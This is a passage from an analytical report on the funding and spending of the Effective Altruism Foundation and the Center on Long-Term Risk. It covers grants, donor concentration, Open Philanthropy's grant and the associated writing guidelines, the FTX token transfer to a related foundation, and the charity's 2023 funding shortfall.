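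Under the usual definition of price, and with EAF's other assumptions unchanged, regranting would have added $690,000 to $737,000, depending on the mix of countries. The net benefit would have been roughly $360,000 to $410,000, at least six times EAF's figure. EAF said it was not very confident in its method and asked readers for corrections. It also suspected that it had underestimated the benefit because some donors might otherwise have switched to less effective charities that were deductible at home.

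By the end of 2019, EAF was looking for another organisation to take over regranting. A higher estimate might not have changed its mind, because its main objection was that the service did little for EAF's work on s-risks.

### The EAF Fund's grants

While EAF was giving up other projects, it started making grants for s-risk research. It launched the EAF Fund in 2018 and made two grants that year: $26,000 to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for surveys on ethical views, and $27,450 to free Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosophy student, from teaching. The three fund managers, Gloor, Vollmer and Brian Tomasik, decided by simple majority. EAF expected to have between $400,000 and $1.5 million to allocate in the fund's first year.

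It fell well short of that. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *First application round of the EAF Fund* (2019), about $800,000 was available for the first open round. The fund made six grants worth $221,306, and in December it still had about $600,000. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* page describes the six:

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Arif Ahmed | A year without teaching, to research decision theory | $81,503 |
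| Tobias Pulver | A master's degree, for a move into AI governance | $63,456 |
| Wild Animal Initiative | Research on wild-animal welfare and the long-term future | $39,200 |
| Miles Tidmarsh and three colleagues | Models of cooperation in technology races | $20,000 |
| Jaime Sevilla | Research on when decisions are time-sensitive | $12,147 |
| Riley Harris | Travel to summer schools and conferences | $5,000 |

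Pulver was a former member of staff, and the Wild Animal Initiative had grown partly out of an EAF project. Together they received 46% of the money. The managers disclosed both connections. They said that two of them had worked with Pulver, but that they were confident enough in their assessment to go ahead. The page also lists later grants to two other former employees, Kaj Sotala and Johannes Treutlein, and again discloses the connection. Oesterheld, the former board member, received $100,000 in 2021 for graduate studies in computer science, but the published reasons for that grant don't mention the board seat.

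Very few people worked on s-risks, so the managers of a fund for the subject were bound to know many of the best applicants. They were also fairly selective. They gave Tidmarsh's group $20,000 instead of the $75,000 it wanted, because outside reviewers doubted the project. But they supported wild-animal research partly because they had so much money available, even though they didn't think it contributed to their main priorities.

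The fund later made larger grants. In October 2021 it awarded $251,060 to the University of Michigan for research on bargaining between intelligent agents, although its managers disagreed about the value of this work. In 2022 it made eight new grants and renewed two others. The largest new grant was $85,144 for Timothy Chan's master's degree in computer science. EAF told the Dutch authorities that the fund had awarded CHF 302,249 that year for computer science and game theory, though the list of grants also includes projects on wild animals and on the ethics of spreading life through space.

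### Spending from 2019 to 2022

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's accounts, employment costs (including payroll taxes, insurance and pensions) rose from 32% of the research project's spending in 2019 to 49% in 2020, while grants and scholarships fell from 21% to 4%.

EAF's outside grantmaking grew slightly in 2020, despite the fall in grants in the project's accounts. The fund's list shows about $286,000 in payments that year, far more than the CHF 50,400 in those accounts, so EAF must have recorded most of the payments elsewhere.

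The foundation as a whole was still passing on much larger sums. These are the main expenses in the Dutch filings, where the Effective Altruism Foundation reported its spending in euros:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and donations | €6,675,608 | €3,344,252 | €1,623,606 |
| Staff | €757,599 | €1,653,886 | €891,080 |
| Everything else | €1,142,243 | €902,318 | €798,586 |
| Total | €8,575,450 | €5,900,456 | €3,313,272 |
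| Grants as a share of the total | 78% | 57% | 49% |

Grants fell by three-quarters in two years. EAF stopped actively promoting REG in 2021 and ended most of its regranting late that year, although it still offered it to Swiss donors in 2022. Staff costs more than doubled in 2021, then nearly halved as part of the research moved to the new British charity.

In 2014 almost all of the grants went to charities that donors had picked. By 2022 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was supporting CLR as its largest programme and paying for the fund's grants to researchers. The Dutch form puts all grants on a single line, so the 49% for 2022 may include money for research that EAF used to run itself and can't be read as the share it gave to outside causes.

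The sister bodies' spending can't simply be added to these totals either. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *EAF US Profit and Loss 2022* shows that the American charity granted $720,000 to other members of the EAF group in 2021 and $2,147,268 in 2022. Any of this money that went to the Swiss foundation in Basel would be counted again when the foundation spent it.

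## Where the money came from and how few donors supplied it

In its plans for 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) said it relied on "a very small number of donors for 80% of our funding" and was looking for more. It did not name the donors or say how many there were. The figure probably refers to money for EAF's own work, since its regranting service alone handled thousands of donations in 2018. If EAF's income roughly matched its 2019 budget of $925,000, these few donors were giving about $740,000 a year.

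EAF hoped to find new donors by advising philanthropists in workshops and one-to-one sessions, and by explaining its research better to non-experts. A year later it had dropped its plans to approach wealthy individuals. It did offer to set up a donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor recommends grants over time) for anyone who shared its values and gave at least $100,000 over two years. This offer could attract only large donors, the kind EAF already depended on.

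### Individuals and other charities in the Dutch filings

The forms that the Effective Altruism Foundation published for the Dutch authorities divide its income by type of donor:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private individuals | €6,495,599 (79%) | €3,472,099 (63%) | €363,124 (11%) |
| Other non-profits | €1,767,431 (21%) | €1,666,190 (30%) | €2,603,081 (77%) |
| Other income | €2,591 (0%) | €338,896 (6%) | €395,829 (12%) |
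| Total | €8,265,621 | €5,477,186 | €3,362,034 |

EAF's early figures include gifts that individuals had meant for other charities, which makes its two-year shift from broad public support to dependence on a few institutions look larger than it was. In 2020 EAF paid out slightly more in grants than it received from individuals, and in 2021 the two amounts were again close. After EAF ended most of its regranting in late 2021, most gifts meant for other charities no longer passed through its accounts.

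In 2020 EAF spent €1,899,842 on everything except grants, and the €1,767,431 it received from non-profits would have covered 93% of that. The true share was lower if, as is probable, some of the non-profits' money went to other charities. Even so, non-profits may well have paid for most of EAF's own work that year, though they supplied only 21% of its income.

Non-profits gave 47% more in 2022 than in 2020, but their share grew much more than that. Their share would have risen to 70% even if they had given the same amount in both years, because the individuals' gifts had almost disappeared.

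The line for non-profits may also include EAF's own sister bodies. If some of the American charity's grants to the rest of the group went to Basel, money that people donated in New York would appear there as income from a non-profit. These forms don't name or count EAF's donors, so they can't confirm the 80% figure or show whether it changed.

### Open Philanthropy's grant

EAF's best-documented donor is Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, then a new donor to EAF, recommended a grant of $1,000,000 over two years for some of EAF's research and general operations. EAF said it could also use the money for grantmaking. At $500,000 a year, the grant was equivalent to about half of EAF's 2020 budget.

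Open Philanthropy shared EAF's aim of preventing suffering, but thought that such speculative, suffering-focused work could be counterproductive unless EAF communicated it carefully. It had therefore "felt ambivalent" about EAF's work, although it was unambiguously positive about some projects.

If preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, as some suffering-focused views hold, a future with nobody in it can seem better than a populated one. A reader could take that as a reason not to prevent human extinction, or even to cause it. EAF felt responsible for making sure that people who came to prioritise s-risks through its writings would also share its cooperative approach and its commitment against violence.

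A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and other grantees in the field to put more emphasis on "shared objectives between different value systems". Open Philanthropy classed the grant as support for the effective altruism community. EAF's staff reviewed the grant page before publication.

### The communication guidelines

Nick Beckstead, then Open Philanthropy's program officer for effective altruism, investigated the grant with Claire Zabel. That year he also worked with EAF on two sets of guidelines for writing about the long-term future, one for each side.

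In its guidelines, EAF asked authors with pessimistic views of the future to consider stressing moral uncertainty and cooperation, to focus on practical questions where possible, and to anticipate misunderstandings. It also encouraged them to include some of the best arguments against their own position and, if appropriate, to mention how widely effective altruists accept those arguments. In separate guidelines, Beckstead asked other authors to highlight beliefs and priorities important to people concerned about s-risks. Beckstead worked hard to get much of the community to read and endorse these guidelines, while EAF sent its own to the most active authors in its field.

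EAF expected the guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example, so it clearly saw a connection between how it wrote and who would fund it. The official who helped draft the guidelines was also investigating the grant. This doesn't prove that the grant depended on the guidelines, and EAF had been moving away from public moral advocacy for some time in response to feedback from the wider community.

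One reader of EAF's plans for 2020 objected that the suffering-focused side had conceded more. The reader argued that people who value happiness and suffering equally should already care about s-risks, which are futures that contain astronomical suffering, so they give up little by mentioning them. Suffering-focused authors, the reader said, had to weaken the case for their own ethical views. The reader also asked whether Beckstead's guidelines mentioned any of those views, such as negative utilitarianism, which prioritizes reducing suffering over increasing happiness.

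Jonas Vollmer, replying for EAF, said that they did not give suffering-focused views as a concrete example but did mention s-risks and flawed futures. Vollmer thought the two documents were fairly similar, since both asked authors to acknowledge moral uncertainty and the other side's important arguments while representing their own views honestly. Vollmer also thought nuanced writing would persuade more people in effective altruism, and said EAF's recent workshops and drafts had drawn much more engagement than its earlier writing on suffering-focused ethics. Vollmer said it seemed fine for authors to still argue against prioritising extinction risks, but was more cautious about advocacy of voluntary human extinction, which might inspire riskier content depending on the framing.

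The reader was right that discussing a practical risk that others worry about is a smaller concession than presenting the best arguments against one's own ethics. But the reader also acknowledged that the exchange could greatly benefit people who mainly wanted more work on s-risks, which was EAF's main aim by 2019. It mostly disadvantaged those who wanted to spread suffering-focused ethics for its own sake, and the reader suggested that they might need a separate organisation.

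Vollmer said that most of the people EAF had consulted were in favour, but EAF listed the process among its mistakes for 2019. It had not sought feedback systematically enough, which left some people in its network dissatisfied, and it should have published the full guidelines sooner. An earlier forum post had mentioned Beckstead's half only in passing, so some readers believed that EAF alone had made concessions in return for grants.

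### The Center for Emerging Risk Research and FTX

Another funder, the Swiss non-profit Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), had much closer ties to EAF. According to the edit history of its EA Forum wiki entry, CERR was founded in 2019 and renamed Polaris Ventures in July 2022. It became Macroscopic Ventures in early 2025. It promised money to CLR in 2020, when CLR was still part of EAF, and later funded the British charity.

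EAF's president, Ruairí Donnelly, co-founded it. Donnelly was also one of the first employees of Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, and became chief of staff of the closely tied exchange FTX when it launched in 2019. ABI's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, a summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute of a report in *WSJ Pro Bankruptcy*, explains how this job helped to finance the foundation:

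1. FTX offered early employees its own digital token, FTT, at 5 cents each, weeks before public trading began at $1.
2. Donnelly asked to exchange $562,000 of salary for FTT, which came to 11.2 million tokens.
3. At Donnelly's request, FTX sent the tokens to the foundation as a grant.
4. The foundation sold tokens on the open market in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly still worked at FTX, and made millions of dollars.

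At the opening price, the tokens were worth about $11.2 million, 20 times what Donnelly had paid. According to CryptoPotato, people familiar with the matter told *The Wall Street Journal* that most of Polaris's wealth came from this transfer. Donnelly was president of EAF in December 2019, so for at least part of this period Donnelly led EAF's board while holding a post at FTX.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. CriptoFácil's *Executivo da FTX gerou milhões para sua fundação usando token FTT* reports that Donnelly's lawyer maintained the tokens had belonged to Donnelly, not FTX. This matters because the administrators of a bankrupt company can sometimes recover money the company gave away, but have a weaker claim to a gift an employee made from their pay.

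CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec's charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* reports that the foundation made $150 million from the tokens, with $30 million still frozen on the exchange. The $150 million figure is doubtful because, according to the article, the foundation sold tokens at $1, and 11.2 million tokens would have had to sell for about $13 each to raise that much. All of these accounts rely on the same *Wall Street Journal* reporting, so they don't confirm one another.

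The foundation's wealth changed quickly. According to the wiki entry, its assets were around $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in May 2021 and $550 million that September, most of it by then hard to sell. In July 2022, four months before FTX failed, the figure was $200 million. Cryptocurrency holdings would explain such swings, but the entry doesn't break down the assets. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* page says the foundation also invested in the first two major funding rounds of the AI company Anthropic. That investment could have become another large source of wealth.

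Macroscopic gave about $30 million in grants in 2025. Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* profile describes a team of 14 in Basel that puts up to $100 million a year into grants and investments. It is less clear who has controlled the organisation. ABI describes Donnelly as a co-founder who helped run it, but this does not establish who the other founders were or how much say each had.

Some of the money for CLR's research therefore probably came from selling FTT. The amount is unknown because neither side has published a full list of payments with their sources. CLR also had influence over the foundation, because its staff advised the foundation on its grants.

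### Related parties in the British accounts

When the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) became a British charity, it had to disclose income from related parties, meaning people or bodies with close ties to the charity or its trustees. CLR reported in its first accounts, which cover the 18 months to the end of 2022, that £2,731,439 of its £3,375,081 income (81%) came from such parties. This is very close to EAF's figure for its main donors four years earlier, although the two figures measure different things.

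| | July 2021 to December 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | £3,375,081 | £3,043,328 | £2,310,362 |
| Grants | £3,302,947 | £3,020,753 | £2,093,892 |
| Donations | £18,774 | £8,904 | £172,252 |
| Income from related parties | £2,731,439 | £1,631,234 | £471,584 |
| Related parties' share | 81% | 54% | 20% |

CLR didn't name the related parties in any of the three sets of accounts. The obvious candidates are Polaris, whose co-founder Donnelly chaired the charity's trustees, and EAF and its sister organisations, which shared board members with the charity and collected donations for it.

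Donnelly stopped being a trustee in July 2023, so Polaris may no longer have counted as a related party after that, even if it gave as much as before. The last row therefore doesn't show whether CLR had found independent funders, because without names, new donors can't be distinguished from old donors whose ties to the board had ended.

The Center on Long-Term Risk did not publish how much EAF passed on to it in donations in 2024. If EAF still counted as a related party, it can't have transferred more than £471,584 that year.

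### The shortfall of 2023

At the end of 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk announced a short-term funding shortfall "due to recent events". It cut its planned budget for 2023 by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. Even after these savings, it had enough money for only six months.

CLR didn't say which events it meant and didn't mention FTX in its appeal. The most likely explanation is the collapse of FTX, which had just happened. If Polaris then had money frozen on the exchange, it would have been harder for Polaris to help.

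CLR asked for at least $750,000, which would make its money last nine months and give it time to seek a grant from a large institution. Its main goal was $2,170,000, enough to operate for 12 months and reverse some of the cuts. With $3,180,000, it could have operated for 15 months and expanded slightly.

The charity's spending before the crisis had made it more vulnerable. In its first 18 months it spent £567,354 on improvements to its London office. At the end of 2022 it had total funds of £1,654,134, but about a third was in fixed assets, mostly the office, and couldn't be used to pay salaries. The charity left the building at the end of 2024 and wrote the improvements down to zero. The spending might have been reasonable if the charity expected its main donors to keep giving, but the money would have been more useful as reserves a few months later.

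The crisis was short, and the Center on Long-Term Risk ended 2023 with a surplus of £1,035,592. Without the £1,631,234 it received from related parties, it would have had a deficit of £595,642, so its recovery still depended on donors with close ties to the charity. Income from everyone else also more than doubled, from £643,642 in the first period to £1,412,094, though payments from Polaris after July may account for part of the increase.

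The Center on Long-Term Risk's transparency page, last updated in October 2026, lists individual donors and four institutions among its funders: Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland. The page gives no amounts, so one of the four could still be paying for most of the work.

An earlier version of the page named the other three institutions as examples but left out Polaris. That version is labelled December 2021, but it includes the 2024 budget and lists Stefan Torges, who became a trustee in July 2023. Polaris was certainly a funder by then. The Center on Long-Term Risk didn't claim the list was complete, and it disclosed the tie to Polaris in its accounts, but a donor who read only the transparency page would have missed the funder with the closest links to the Center's board.

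### What large donors made possible

Relying on a few donors saved a lot of fundraising work. From July 2021 to the end of 2024, the British charity recorded £22,845 in fundraising costs and £8,728,771 in income, or about 26 pence per £100 of income. The true cost was higher, because researchers and managers also spend time writing appeals and talking to funders, but it was probably still small. EAF's earlier attempts to recruit new philanthropists had taken up staff time and mostly failed.

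Large donors could also fund research on a scale that EAF could never have afforded. In May 2021 CERR committed $15 million, about 15 times EAF's 2020 budget, to the Cooperative AI Foundation. CLR's staff had helped to set up this British charity for research on how AI systems can cooperate. CERR committed another $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a laboratory in the same field. The money helped to establish the subject outside CLR, where other researchers could judge and build on it.

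There was little sign that the general public would have paid for such work. The donations that CLR recorded separately from grants in 2023 came to £8,904, enough to cover less than two days of its spending. Some people also gave to CLR through EAF's sister bodies, and the accounts may count their gifts as grants. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, wrote a testimonial for CLR's appeal that criticised it for spending effort on "obvious dead-ends", but he still thought the job worth attempting and pointed out that nobody else was trying to do it.
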